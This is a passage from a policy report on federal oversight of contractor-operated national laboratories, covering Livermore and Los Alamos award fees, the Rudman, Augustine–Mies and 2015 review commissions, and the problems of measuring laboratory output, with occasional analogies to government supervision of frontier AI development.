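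The federal staff who work with an operator every day recommend its fee, but a fee-determining official at headquarters makes the final decision. The operator may ask to meet this official in the two weeks after the year ends, but the official sets the amount alone and can depart from the plan's figures. In NNSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Award Fee Determination* (2025), for example, an official in Washington wrote to the manager of the Savannah River field office about the fee for that site's operator.

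The Office of Science gives letter grades instead, with separate ones for science and for management. At Lawrence Berkeley, which the University of California runs without partners, the grades affect both the fee and possible contract extensions, according to Berkeley Lab (2026). The contract published by the University of California caps Berkeley's performance fee at about $10.9 million for fiscal year 2026, much less than the estimated $59.8 million in award fee that Livermore's operator could earn that year in addition to a fixed fee.

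### Livermore's grade for fiscal year 2025

The available fees and ratings below come from NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). Multiplying each goal's available fee by its percentage gives the amount earned.

| Goal | Weight | Fee available | Rating | Fee earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 40% | $20.43 million | Excellent, 93% | $19.00 million |
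| Global nuclear security | 10% | $5.11 million | Excellent, 95% | $4.85 million |
| Science and technology | 10% | $5.11 million | Excellent, 98% | $5.01 million |
| Operations, including safety and security | 15% | $7.66 million | Very Good, 76% | $5.82 million |
| Construction and infrastructure | 10% | $5.11 million | Very Good, 90% | $4.60 million |
| Leadership | 15% | $7.66 million | Excellent, 95% | $7.28 million |
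| Total | 100% | $51.08 million | Excellent, 91% | $46.56 million |

*Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* (Robbins, 2024) put the operator's fixed fee for the previous year at $31.7 million. If the fixed fee was about the same in 2025, the operator earned roughly $78 million in total that year.

Livermore received $2.81 billion from the Department of Energy for fiscal year 2025, according to the department's *Laboratory Table* (2026). The award fee was about 1.7 percent of that amount, and the total fee about 2.8 percent. Both fees were a somewhat smaller share of Livermore's total funding, because other agencies also pay it for work.

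A drop of one rating in one goal would have cost the operator little. If the score for the nuclear weapons goal, which has the largest weight, had fallen from 93 percent to the Very Good range, the operator would have lost between $0.6 million and $3.5 million. For science and technology, the loss would have been between $0.4 million and $1.1 million. The operations goal was at the bottom of Very Good. Losing one more percentage point would have reduced its rating to Good and cost the operator about $77,000, and a fall to the bottom of Good would have cost $1.9 million.

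NNSA found several problems under the operations goal. The laboratory's security organization was slow to escalate incidents and correct known faults, and its records of them were incomplete. Weaknesses persisted in the system for tracking nuclear material. Staff had not returned more than 200 radiation badges since 2019, which could make exposure records inaccurate. The operator lost $1.8 million for all shortfalls under this goal, which also covers cybersecurity, finance, legal work and purchasing.

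Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that opposes the laboratory's weapons work, argued in *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore* that the overall "Excellent" hid serious failures. The group has a point, since 85 percent of the overall grade depends on other things. However, the public knows about the security problems only because NNSA described them in its report, where the written findings are more informative than the grade.

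### How NNSA has used the fee

NNSA made its first large fee cut when the University of California still ran Los Alamos alone. In fiscal year 2004, the laboratory suspended operations after two classified computer disks appeared to be missing. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed, but they found serious weaknesses in safety and in the control of classified material. The university could have earned $8.7 million that year. It lost $2.1 million for an "unsatisfactory" rating in operations, and NNSA's administrator, Linton Brooks, took away another $3 million because he thought that loss was too small for the failures. The university received $2.9 million, and NNSA (2005) called the fee cut the largest ever imposed on a national laboratory.

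A much larger fee cut followed in 2014, after a drum of Los Alamos waste burst in an underground repository. NNSA paid the laboratory's operator, by then a partnership that included Bechtel, $6.25 million out of a possible $63.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). Project On Government Oversight (2014), a watchdog group, noted that the operator had earned $51.9 million the year before.

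The ratings alone do not explain the 90 percent fee cut. NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2014) rated the laboratory's nuclear weapons and other national security work Very Good, and only operations Unsatisfactory. But NNSA also declared a "first degree" performance failure, a category for accidents that cause more than $2.5 million in damage or cleanup costs. It then also reduced the fixed fee, which is normally guaranteed.

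The $57 million cut was still small compared with the cost of the damage. *More WIPP Fallout* (Nuclear Watch New Mexico, 2014) reports another watchdog group's estimate that reopening the repository would cost half a billion dollars, about nine times the cut. That group expected the figure to double.

NNSA also refused the operator an extra year of contract and revoked a year it had already granted. It was less severe with Sandia's operator. At about the same time, the department's Inspector General found that Sandia's operator had illegally spent federal money lobbying Congress to extend its contract. That operator still received 93 percent of its award fee, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent* (2015).

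### Extensions for operators that missed the mark

The extra contract year that NNSA revoked had been controversial from the start. Under the contracts in force in 2012, the operators of Los Alamos and Livermore could gain an additional year if they earned at least 80 percent of their award fee and met other conditions. Livermore's operator earned 78 percent and Los Alamos's earned 68 percent, but both got the extension.

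Neile Miller, the fee-determining official, raised Livermore's fee by $541,527, just enough to reach the 80 percent threshold for earning a contract year. NNSA published no reason for the increase, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Earned Award Term After NNSA HQ Intervention* (2014). Livermore's operator earned $44.5 million in total fee that year, so the increase secured a contract year worth roughly eighty times as much. For Los Alamos, Miller waived the threshold because the laboratory had made progress on a delayed security project, whose cost had risen from $213 million to $254 million.

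Allison Bawden, an assistant director at GAO, told an industry conference that NNSA had done itself a "tremendous disservice" and asked whether future bidders would take the terms of these contracts seriously, ExchangeMonitor reported. NNSA's spokesman replied, in Government Executive's *NNSA Defends Contract Extensions but Congressional Scrutiny Expected* (2013), that ratings had to reflect all of a contractor's assignments rather than just one. This is a reasonable way to grade a laboratory, but it does not justify the waiver, because the 68 percent already combined the results of all the assignments.

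Congress responded by requiring NNSA to report any future waivers to the committees that oversee and fund it. The operator of Los Alamos earned no extension for 2013 or 2014.

### Whether the grades track performance

Most operators receive nearly the same high grade. For fiscal year 2025, five of NNSA's eight sites earned about 92 percent and Livermore earned 91, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. Los Alamos earned 89 percent even though some of its construction projects had overrun so far that they needed more money.

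NNSA rated the overall performance of Savannah River's operator as Very Good, but the operator earned only about $13 million of a possible $32 million in incentives tied to clearly defined milestones. The low payout may reflect the site's particular trouble with a plutonium facility more than the method of grading. Still, it suggests that officials find it harder to be generous when the contract specifies what has to be finished and when.

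The Blue Ribbon Commission noticed the pattern of high grades as early as 2003, and GAO's *Performance Evaluations Could Better Assess Management and Operating Contractor Costs* (2019) found that the department generally paid its operators more than 90 percent of the available incentives. The operators may deserve these grades, since the department chooses them carefully and keeps them for a long time. But the evaluations contain too little information about cost to show whether they do. ExecutiveGov reported that GAO attributed this gap to department policies that did not require evaluators to assess cost performance specifically. The department had spent about $193 billion through these contracts in ten years.

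NNSA's grading also failed to detect a security weakness at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, where three protesters broke into the most secure area in 2012. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the operator had rated its own security management "excellent" in the preceding evaluation, and NNSA had accepted the rating. NNSA penalized the operator heavily after the break-in, awarding it only 57 percent of its fee for fiscal year 2013, a loss of almost $33 million, according to *NNSA Releases Detailed FY 2013 Fee Info for Weapons Complex Sites* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014).

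The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General has also questioned the evidence behind the fees. Its *Performance Management Process at the Idaho National Laboratory* (2022) reviewed how officials had graded the laboratory's operator and awarded it about $15 million. The auditors made four recommendations and warned that future audits would question any award fee that the department could not fully support.

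Two GAO reviews from the summer of 2026 examined the department's nuclear cleanup contractors rather than its laboratories, but both are relevant to the use of annual grades and fees. In August GAO found that field offices had judged contractors' assurance systems without a clear basis. The department had never defined what made such a system effective, and every field office in the review reported recurring problems. NNSA uses the same kind of system as evidence for its laboratory grades.

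In July GAO compared cleanup task orders and found that those placing more risk on the contractor generally had the lowest cost growth. This is some evidence that contractors respond to money when enough of it is at stake. But the department may reserve such terms for predictable work, and a research laboratory does much less of that kind of work.

### Whether the money changes what operators do

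The owners put almost no capital into Livermore, so a fee of tens of millions of dollars a year is a very good return for them, even though it is only 2.8 percent of the laboratory's budget. They therefore have a strong reason to want the contract, but much less reason to care about losing a few points on one goal, especially since several owners share any lost fee.

NNSA's own leaders told the National Research Council committee that earning the award fee was not a significant motivator for the laboratories. At Los Alamos, the possible fee rose about sevenfold between 2004 and 2014, yet the later failure was far more costly than the earlier one. A single laboratory cannot prove that larger fees do not work, but this is a discouraging result for a policy meant to buy better management. A frontier AI developer with billions of dollars in commercial revenue would have even less reason to change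 its behavior over a fee of this size.

The fee could still influence small decisions, and some scientists worry that it favors compliance over research. How the fee is divided among goals gives some support to this worry. Science and technology accounted for 15 percent of Livermore's award fee in fiscal year 2024. The following year NNSA added a separate goal for construction and reduced science to 10 percent, about the level the National Research Council found in 2013. These percentages understate the role of science, though, because the nuclear weapons goal also covers supercomputing and fusion experiments.

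The way NNSA has graded science is a bigger problem than how much weight it gives science in the grade. In 2012 Livermore's operator lost $1.3 million because its giant laser had missed two milestones, including ignition, the point at which a fusion reaction sustains itself. It lost another $3.1 million that year for weaknesses in institutional management. The laser eventually achieved ignition, and in fiscal year 2025 an experiment released four times as much energy as the laser delivered to the target. The missed deadline had shown only that the physics was harder than planned. An operator that loses money whenever an ambitious experiment runs late has a reason to promise easier ones.

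The 2014 science rating for Los Alamos was misleading for another reason. NNSA praised the research but rated the whole objective only Satisfactory, because it also covered environmental cleanup and the waste drum.

The sponsor can also use grades to reward things that have little to do with running a laboratory well. Under the leadership goal for 2025, NNSA credited Livermore's managers with acting promptly on executive orders about diversity programs and with removing public references to climate change. It also credited the operator with agreeing to a noncompetitive extension of its own contract.

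Defenders of the system reply that contractors care more about their reputation and the contract itself than about the yearly fee. This is persuasive for universities. The University of California ran two weapons laboratories for half a century for modest fees, so money was probably not its main motive. The argument is less persuasive for companies such as Bechtel, which bid only after NNSA had raised the fees.

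Losing the contract is a much bigger financial threat to either kind of operator than a lower grade. Total fees at Livermore were $76 million in 2024, more than twenty times the most that a one-step drop in any single goal would have cost the operator in 2025. NNSA has taken contract years away at Los Alamos. But Livermore's operator has its contract until September 2031, so it has little reason to fear losing it over an ordinary bad grade.

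## How federal oversight grew and what review commissions found

The Department of Energy grades its operators each year after the work is finished, and also supervises them during the work through directives, approvals and inspections. This supervision became much more detailed over several decades.

The original arrangement let the operator decide how to do the work. Under what Gallo calls transactional oversight, federal officials observe, review or approve individual activities, so they end up making many of those decisions themselves. Some reviewers have complained that this interference wastes the benefit of hiring an operator, while others have said the department still fails to control its laboratories.

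### Calls for closer control in the 1990s

In 1992 a Senate subcommittee reported that FFRDCs across the government worked under an "inadequate, inconsistent patchwork" of cost, accounting and auditing controls. It said these gaps had contributed to the waste or misuse of millions of dollars. Since the early 1990s GAO has kept the Department of Energy's contract management on its High-Risk List of the federal programs most exposed to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement. In 2009 GAO narrowed the entry to major contracts and projects at NNSA and the department's environmental cleanup office. Gallo notes that GAO still saw problems there in 2025.

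Pressure for federal control rose sharply in 1999, after allegations that China had obtained nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories. In March President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to investigate. Former senator Warren Rudman led a panel of four, which had about 90 days to do the work. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses and visited five laboratories and plants.

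The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) praised the Department of Energy's science but called its security record the worst its members had ever seen. By the time Congress created the department in 1977, designs for advanced nuclear weapons had turned up on library shelves open to the public at Los Alamos. Staff had received little training about espionage, and nobody was clearly accountable because there were several chains of command. The board found that most of the problems the department started with still existed in 1999.

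A presidential panel concluded that the Department of Energy was "incapable of reforming itself," even under an active secretary. Government Executive's *President's panel blasts DOE 'insolence' on security* (1999) recounts one of the panel's examples, in which a task force drew up a careful list of reforms in December 1990, but a new administration arrived two years later with different priorities.

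The panel proposed moving weapons research either into a semi-autonomous agency within the department or into an independent agency like NASA. Its members disagreed about which was better and left the choice to the President and Congress, but all opposed giving the laboratories to the Defense Department. They also warned that reorganization would almost certainly not be enough, because security depended mostly on the attitudes of the people who worked there.

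Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had said he would recommend a veto of legislation before Congress, but the Rudman report changed the debate, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies. Late in 1999 Congress chose the semi-autonomous option and created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) within the Energy Department. *Hill blasts DOE security* (Route Fifty, 2000) reported that by the following April, an Armed Services panel in Congress had judged the new agency too weak and too dependent on the department.

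The reorganization was supposed to simplify supervision. Representative Tim Murphy, who chaired a 2016 hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE for the 21st Century* (2017), said it had instead added offices, audits and lines of reporting. NNSA built up its own headquarters staff while the department kept people working on the same subjects.

### How item-by-item approval works

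Failures at a few laboratories led to tighter rules for all of them. A commission that Congress set up to review the 17 national laboratories described how trust broke down on both sides (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015). The laboratories hid some of their contacts with Congress and other agencies, reported problems late and started new programs quietly. The Department of Energy did not trust what the laboratories told it, so it added milestones, budget limits and instructions about how to do the work.

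Many of the department's directives covered routine matters such as human resources and business services, where the commission thought special rules added little. In construction, some industry standards were more up to date than the department's, so a subcontractor trained to the newer standard could put the laboratory in technical breach of its contract.

Requests often had to pass through several levels of approval. Almost anyone in the chain could refuse a request, but only the top level could approve it. Each level also added its own margin of safety, which made the final decision more cautious.

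Many field offices had substantially more federal staff than other agencies used to oversee their FFRDCs. At Livermore, the local office did over 1,000 walkthroughs a year in addition to its formal audits and inspections. Auditors from elsewhere in the department and from outside it also visited. Glauthier and colleagues found duplicate assessments at almost every laboratory, but the problem was worse at the NNSA laboratories.

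The budget was another means of control, and it could leave a laboratory with money it was unable to spend on the work that needed it. For fiscal year 2014, Congress divided the nuclear weapons appropriation among 70 programs, projects and activities. The department split these into 321 accounting codes, which became 1,278 separate pots of money once distributed among the sites. Including funds from earlier years, there were 2,369. NNSA could move at most $5 million or 10 percent, whichever was lower, between the main budget lines without asking Congress, and approval took three to six months.

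*Turning the Page*, a June 2013 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the liberal Center for American Progress and the conservative Heritage Foundation, criticized this system. As Gallo summarizes the argument, a growing chain of officials approved in advance, and then double-checked, decisions that research teams and laboratory managers should have made themselves. The think tanks wanted the department to punish an operator that failed, if necessary by firing it, without imposing new rules on the others. That would be fairer to well-run laboratories, though replacement operators are scarce.

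### Letting operators check themselves

Since 2002 the department has been trying to replace some of its own inspections with contractor assurance systems. The operator measures its performance, audits its own work in areas such as finance and safety, and gives the field office access to the results. Federal staff then check whether the system is reliable and concentrate their inspections on the most dangerous operations.

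Where this worked, it reduced the burden considerably. Glauthier and colleagues reported that some field offices had cut their staff by half. The Office of Science arranged a peer review of the systems at its ten laboratories. The review found that the systems varied in quality, and it helped spread the better methods.

The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises the government on management, warned in January 2013 that some of the systems were immature and that the department needed to verify whether they could catch problems early. The warning came months after the break-in at Y-12, where NNSA had accepted the operator's "excellent" rating of its own security. In 2015 GAO found that NNSA still had not fully established policies for using the information from these systems, so its field offices followed inconsistent procedures.

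The government sponsor therefore needs its own experts even when there is an assurance system. They have to know enough about the work to tell whether the system is good or only produces reassuring reports. An agency supervising frontier AI development would find it hard to maintain that expertise if most of the people who had it worked for the operator.

### The Augustine–Mies panel

Congress responded to the Y-12 break-in by creating a 12-member panel, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013, to study how the government ran the whole nuclear weapons complex. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's strategic forces. The members reviewed thousands of pages of documents, visited most of the major sites and heard from many witnesses.

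The advisory panel found in its interim review in March 2014 that NNSA had failed and that the agency and the laboratories distrusted each other, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014). The unanimous final report, released that November, did not question the reliability of the nuclear weapons themselves. Augustine later described Naval Reactors, the part of NNSA that develops reactors for warships, as enormously successful.

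Mies (2016), in *Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman, Admiral Richard Mies*, traced the problems to a loss of attention from presidents, Congress and military leaders after the Cold War. He also thought Congress had been naive to expect a semi-autonomous agency to solve cultural problems. The Secretary of Energy must certify the safety and performance of nuclear weapons to the President every year, and the weapons account for more than 40 percent of the department's budget. No secretary was therefore likely to give up control over them, which left NNSA's managers with responsibility but without clear authority.

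The panel recommended an Office of Nuclear Security inside the department, after rejecting the options of leaving NNSA as it was or making it fully independent. The secretary would set policy, and a director serving at least six years would have full authority to carry it out. The Rudman panel had proposed nearly the opposite. Both panels found the existing lines of authority confused, but the historical record does not show which remedy was right, because no independent civilian agency has run the weapons program since Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977.

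Several of the 19 recommendations concerned the operators. The panel wanted to replace award fees, which it thought had diverted energy from the mission, with fixed fees, and to reward good performance with contract extensions. It also called for fewer audits and data requests, and for changes to field office staffing.

The watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico objected to this part of the report in a response titled *NNSA Governance Advisory Panel Condones Diminishing Federal Oversight Of Failing Contractors*.

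### The 2015 laboratory commission

Congress gave the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories a broader task in the appropriations act for fiscal year 2014. It asked whether the department's laboratories served its priorities, duplicated one another's work and cost too much, and how well the department supervised them. The secretary chose nine commissioners from a list prepared by the President's science advisers. They visited all 17 laboratories, heard 85 witnesses at public meetings and interviewed staff at more than 100 offices in government and elsewhere.

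Glauthier and colleagues judged the laboratories' research to be of high quality, found no excessive duplication and thought the costs reasonable. Overhead at the laboratories outside NNSA was comparable to that at the 20 universities with the largest research spending. Their main criticism was of the laboratories' relationship with the department, where micromanagement had created a "stealth overhead" by taking up professional staff's time.

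The commission made 36 recommendations. The most practical was a yearly operating plan of fewer than ten pages for each laboratory, covering its main activities, priorities and milestones. Once the department and the laboratory agreed on the plan, the laboratory would be free to carry it out as long as it kept the department informed. Ordinary federal, state and national standards would replace the department's own for unclassified work without nuclear or other serious hazards. Field offices would focus on supporting the mission, and a single point of control would screen requests for data.

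The commissioners also compared the contractor-operated laboratories with the one that federal employees run, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. They found its research less consistent than that of the best laboratories and suggested that the department consider hiring a contractor to run the research side. But only about 10 percent of the laboratory's funding supported its own research, and its director also had to oversee a large contracting operation. The weaker results may have come from that divided role as much as from federal employment.

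### Where the inquiries agree and differ

| | Augustine–Mies panel | Laboratory commission |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The nuclear weapons complex | All 17 national laboratories |
| Main diagnosis | Neglect by national leaders and confused authority | Broken trust, with fault on both sides |
| NNSA | Replace it with an office under the secretary | No proposal to change its status |
| Operator's fee | Fixed | Fixed |
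| Main reward for good work | A longer contract | More freedom from supervision |

Both groups found that a partnership had turned into a distrustful relationship between customer and contractor, and that duplicate oversight was slowing the work. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence because Augustine, whose former company operated Sandia, belonged to both. Many of the people they heard from were also subject to the oversight and had an interest in reducing it.

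Earlier reviews had reached a similar diagnosis. The commission counted over 50 reviews of the laboratories in four decades and found "a strikingly consistent pattern of criticism." Mies also put the number of earlier studies at about 50 and admitted that little in the panel's own report was new. So many similar findings make the problem hard to dismiss, though they are not fully independent, because later reviewers had read the earlier reports.

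The commission saw better relations at the Office of Science's laboratories and wanted other parts of the department to copy that office's methods for planning and for judging research. This is evidence that the same contract can produce a working partnership, though the methods might not work as well at NNSA, since most of the Office of Science's work is unclassified and does not involve weapons. A government AI laboratory that had to protect its models from foreign spies would probably face supervision closer to NNSA's.

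Complaints of too much oversight and too little can both be correct. Glauthier and colleagues found that the department had good written policies for managing large construction projects, but that staff often followed them in form only and skipped independent cost analyses to save time. At the same time, federal restrictions limited scientists' travel to conferences. In 2025, GAO raised concerns about workforce planning, project management and the monitoring of overruns. Requiring more approvals for routine business would not address any of these.

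Reviewers still disagree about how far to trust an operator's account of itself. The two inquiries recommended that federal overseers rely on it more, with some verification, while GAO and the National Academy of Public Administration doubted that the verification was good enough. The experience at Y-12 supports their doubts, at least where a single failure could be very serious.

### What the government carried out

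Ernest Moniz, Secretary of Energy when both reports came out, accepted much of the criticism. He had already revived a council of laboratory directors and a board that brought them together with department officials. In February 2016 the department published a formal response meant to repair its relationship with the labs, which *Moniz lays out steps to fix 'broken' relationship with labs* (Marshall, 2016) called "broken". The commissioners praised his efforts but feared they would not continue after he left office.

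Congress set up another panel in 2016, through the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration, to track reform at NNSA. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Should Publish Plan for 'Entire Nuclear Security Enterprise'* (2018) reports that the panel was still urging NNSA's new head that year to write a plan for where the weapons complex should be in ten years. The National Academies later said a new nuclear strategy provided clearer direction, but warned that circumstances "could easily change under a different political climate." In September 2022 NNSA published its own proposals for reforming the conditions under which it and its contractors worked, according to a GAO summary republished by OrangeSlices AI.

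The government has not adopted some of the main recommendations. NNSA is still a semi-autonomous agency, and it still pays award fees at Livermore, more than a decade after both inquiries advised against them.

In August 2026, the Department of Energy announced updated rules for its laboratories, plants and sites. Its announcement, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), cited more than three decades of recommendations to simplify those rules. The first phase of the initiative, earlier called Project Velocity, revised or canceled about 58 directives, 34 of which were in Lawrence Berkeley's contract, according to Berkeley Lab (2026).

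The reform is meant to remove duplicate and outdated requirements so that scientists, engineers and technicians spend less time on them. The department says it has kept strong protections for workers, the public, the environment and nuclear security. The figure of 58 combines cancellations with revisions, which can be large or small, so it does not measure how much lighter the rules have become. Berkeley also had to rewrite its own policies, procedures and training before the changes could take full effect, and it expected to do this over the following weeks and months. New directives alone do not remove the award fees, overlapping audits or divided budgets that the two inquiries also criticized.

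There is no measured evidence yet that the reform has saved time or money, and the department's announcement gave no estimate of either. One possible test would be to count outside assessments at each laboratory now and compare them with the 2015 commission's counts for fiscal year 2014. This could show whether operators face fewer inspections, but judging whether the change was safe would require a separate review of accidents and security lapses.

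## What the laboratories have produced and how output is measured

Reviewers who criticized the Department of Energy's management of its laboratories often praised the science. Their praise is hard to support with numbers, because much of the work is secret and it ranges from particle physics to warhead engineering.

Spending is easier to count than output. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026) put the 41 FFRDCs' R&D spending at $31.8 billion, of which the federal government paid 98.4 percent. Productivity measures divide some count of results by a spending figure like this one, and either number can be misleading.

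### Papers, patents, prizes and visitors

Published papers are the easiest results to count, and citations give some idea of their influence. But publishing habits differ between fields, and a paper from a large physics experiment can list hundreds of authors at dozens of institutions, each of which may count it as its own. Weapons designers write many of their findings in classified reports, which no public database includes.

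Patents are a measure of practical invention, but a researcher can patent something trivial and leave a valuable idea unpatented. A license is better evidence that somebody wants the invention, but licenses have brought in little money. *Reinventing public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001) reported that the Department of Energy's laboratories earned $5.5 million from licenses in fiscal year 1997, while spending $3.4 billion on research (both in 1995 dollars). A public laboratory may license technology cheaply to spread it, so low income does not prove that the technology was useless.

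The number of joint projects with companies depends partly on politics. The laboratories had one active cooperative research agreement with industry in 1990 and 1,677 in 1996. In 1997 they had 749, because the department had cut back the program after Republican members of Congress asked whether it was corporate welfare. In fiscal year 2025, businesses paid for $257 million of the FFRDCs' research, less than 1 percent of the total.

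Major prizes recognize exceptional work, but they are rare and often come decades afterwards. *Local Returns to Federal Innovation Investment* (Helper, Makan and Shoag, 2026) cites an American Physical Society account that credits Brookhaven with seven Nobel Prizes. Several of the winners were university physicists who used its accelerators, so the laboratory deserves only part of the credit. Smaller prizes are more frequent but less selective. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *2026 FLC Awards* (2026) lists both contractor-run Sandia and the government-run Agricultural Research Service among the winners.

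Tens of thousands of outside scientists use the Office of Science's X-ray sources, particle accelerators and supercomputers each year. These user counts indicate demand for the equipment but not the value of the research, and a student's two-day visit can count as much as a team's year-long project.

The public cannot examine the weapons laboratories' most important result, their yearly assessment of whether US warheads remain safe and reliable without explosive testing. The United States stopped that testing in 1992, and the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have made the assessment every year since. The directors are partly judging their own laboratories' work, though Los Alamos and Livermore also check each other's. A secret government AI laboratory would be just as hard for outsiders to judge, but its sponsor could at least test the models.

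### Comparing Los Alamos with Berkeley

Suppose Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley each published 2,000 papers in a year. This number is invented, but the spending figures below come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026). The second row is each laboratory's 2024 spending multiplied by the share of its spending that went to basic research in fiscal year 2025.

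| Spending used for the comparison | Los Alamos | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| All federally funded research and development | $3.92 billion, or 0.5 papers per million dollars | $1.14 billion, or 1.8 papers per million dollars |
| Basic research only | $0.31 billion, or 6.4 papers per million dollars | $1.05 billion, or 1.9 papers per million dollars |

Berkeley looks 3.4 times as productive as Los Alamos in papers per dollar of total research spending. If only basic research spending is counted, Los Alamos looks 3.3 times as productive as Berkeley, although the paper counts are the same.

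Both comparisons are unfair. The first includes the cost of weapons research that Los Alamos cannot publish. The second leaves out the cost of applied research, even though some of the 2,000 papers would have come from it. Using the whole laboratory budget would distort the comparison further by adding the cost of making plutonium cores for warheads, which is factory work.

The amount of research at Los Alamos depends on who reports it. The laboratory reported $3.9 billion of federally funded research spending for fiscal year 2024. Federal agencies recorded only about $1.0 billion in research commitments to it that year, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research and experimental development*. The agencies probably classify much less of the laboratory's work as research, since differences in timing between commitments and spending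 are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. Dividing the laboratory's output by the agencies' figure instead of its own would make its output per dollar appear nearly four times as high.

### The apparent fall in basic research

A change in reporting also explains most of the fall Gallo reports in basic research's share of the FFRDCs' federally funded work, from 38 percent in fiscal year 2007 to 21 percent in 2024.

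Ten percentage points of the fall came in 2013. Until then, Los Alamos had wrongly reported all its spending as basic research, including some that was not research at all. That year it reclassified 91 percent of its research as applied, according to notes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

If Los Alamos did about the same mix of work in 2007 as in 2013, the correct share of basic research at all the centers in 2007 was about 25 percent, not 38. The later figures also include about $2 billion a year of work that centers run by two nonprofits, MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation, had previously left out. Almost none of it was basic research. Adding a similar amount to the 2007 total lowers the share to about 22 percent. This rough estimate suggests that the real decline was only a point or two.

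### What patent records show

Jaffe and Lerner studied 23 Department of Energy FFRDCs to see whether laws passed in the 1980s had encouraged them to patent and license more inventions. The department's patent database did not list the laboratory where each invention was made, so they used contract numbers and inventors' addresses to trace 3,185 patents to particular laboratories. They also counted how often later patents cited each one, and adjusted for differences between technologies.

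The laboratories' successful patent applications rose from about 200 in 1981 to more than 450 in 1993, even though their inflation-adjusted research spending fell. The laboratories had started the 1980s with far fewer patents per research dollar than universities, but by 1993 the two were about equal. Universities had increased their patenting partly by applying for weaker patents, which received fewer citations, while citations to the laboratories' patents held steady or rose slightly.

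This is good evidence that the laboratories responded to the new policy. The comparison with universities is less informative, because universities did a larger share of basic research, which is less likely to lead to patents.

Jaffe and Lerner found that university-run laboratories had almost twice as many patents as the others, after adjusting for research spending, subject matter and how widely their inventions ranged across technologies. But few laboratories switched between university and company operators, so Jaffe and Lerner could not separate the operator's effect from other lasting differences between laboratories. When they tried to allow for those differences, the estimate became too uncertain to establish an effect.

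Changing the operator had no clear effect on the number of patents. In the simpler analysis, patents from within two years of a change received about one extra citation each, but this result rested on only 15 yearly observations and weakened once the analysis allowed for differences between laboratories. At Idaho, the department rated Lockheed's efforts to commercialize inventions highly, but decided in 1998 to put the contract out to bid because of concerns about worker safety and a cleanup project.

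*Public science and public innovation* (2011) found that financial incentives under a 1986 law and internal funding for technology transfer increased patenting at national laboratories. A rise in patents can therefore come from the incentive to file as well as from better research.

Patent applications also rise more slowly than research spending. A study by the economist Albert Link found that a 10 percent rise in research spending per 100 scientists at federal laboratories was associated with a rise of only 1.5 to 2 percent in patent applications, according to ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank. At that rate, applications per dollar fall by about 7 percent, so a laboratory can look less productive simply because its scientists have more expensive equipment.

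### Effects on nearby businesses

A laboratory can also help firms that never license its patents. For example, its staff may move to local companies or start their own, and local engineers may learn from its research. These benefits are hard to measure because doing so requires estimating what would have happened without the laboratory.

*Knowledge Spillovers and Local Outcomes* (Helper, Makan and Shoag, 2026) compares places the government chose for laboratories in the 1940s and 1950s with runners-up identified from archives, and with comparison groups built from other counties with similar histories. Officials had chosen many of the sites for security or political reasons rather than for their local industries.

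Research on the laboratories found that people outside them obtained more patents, starting about five to ten years after a laboratory opened. The new patents shifted toward the laboratories' research fields and cited laboratory patents more often. Men who already lived in the area earned about 5 percent more than similar residents of counties that were runners-up for a laboratory, and those with college degrees earned about 25 percent more. These benefits appeared despite heavy secrecy around nuclear research.

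Local retail sales also grew. Each dollar of laboratory budget was associated with about 48 cents of extra sales in 1948 and more than five dollars by 1970. Helper and colleagues describe this as a simple ratio, not proof that one dollar caused five dollars of growth. They also checked whether the laboratories had harmed research elsewhere by drawing scientists away, and found no decline in publications by the scientists' former co-authors.

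The comparison of operators is the weakest part of this work. In 1957, counties with university-run laboratories had 0.57 extra patents per million dollars of budget, and counties with company-run laboratories had 0.53. By 1970 the figures were 1.01 and 0.28. Helper and colleagues attribute the gap partly to universities' practice of publishing openly and exchanging staff.

But the groups contained only five university-run and three company-run laboratories. Argonne accounted for 182 extra patents in 1970, while the net total for all five university-run laboratories was 215. Argonne and Brookhaven were also on the edges of Chicago and New York during rapid suburban growth, which the comparison counties may not fully match.

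The operators also did different work. Union Carbide, the chemical company that ran Oak Ridge, treated much of the knowledge from its uranium work as secret or proprietary, and a university doing the same work would have faced many of the same restrictions. Los Alamos, which is in neither group, was run by a university and had only modest local effects, which suggests that secrecy and a remote location can matter more than the operator.

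The university-run laboratories generate local patents at about the same cost as medical research grants. Helper and colleagues estimate $5.2 million per additional outside patent at the laboratories, compared with about $4.5 million for grants from the National Institutes of Health and $195,000 for the Department of Energy's small-business grants. They caution that these studies measured different kinds of patents over different periods. Generating outside patents was never the laboratories' main purpose.

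### The National Ignition Facility

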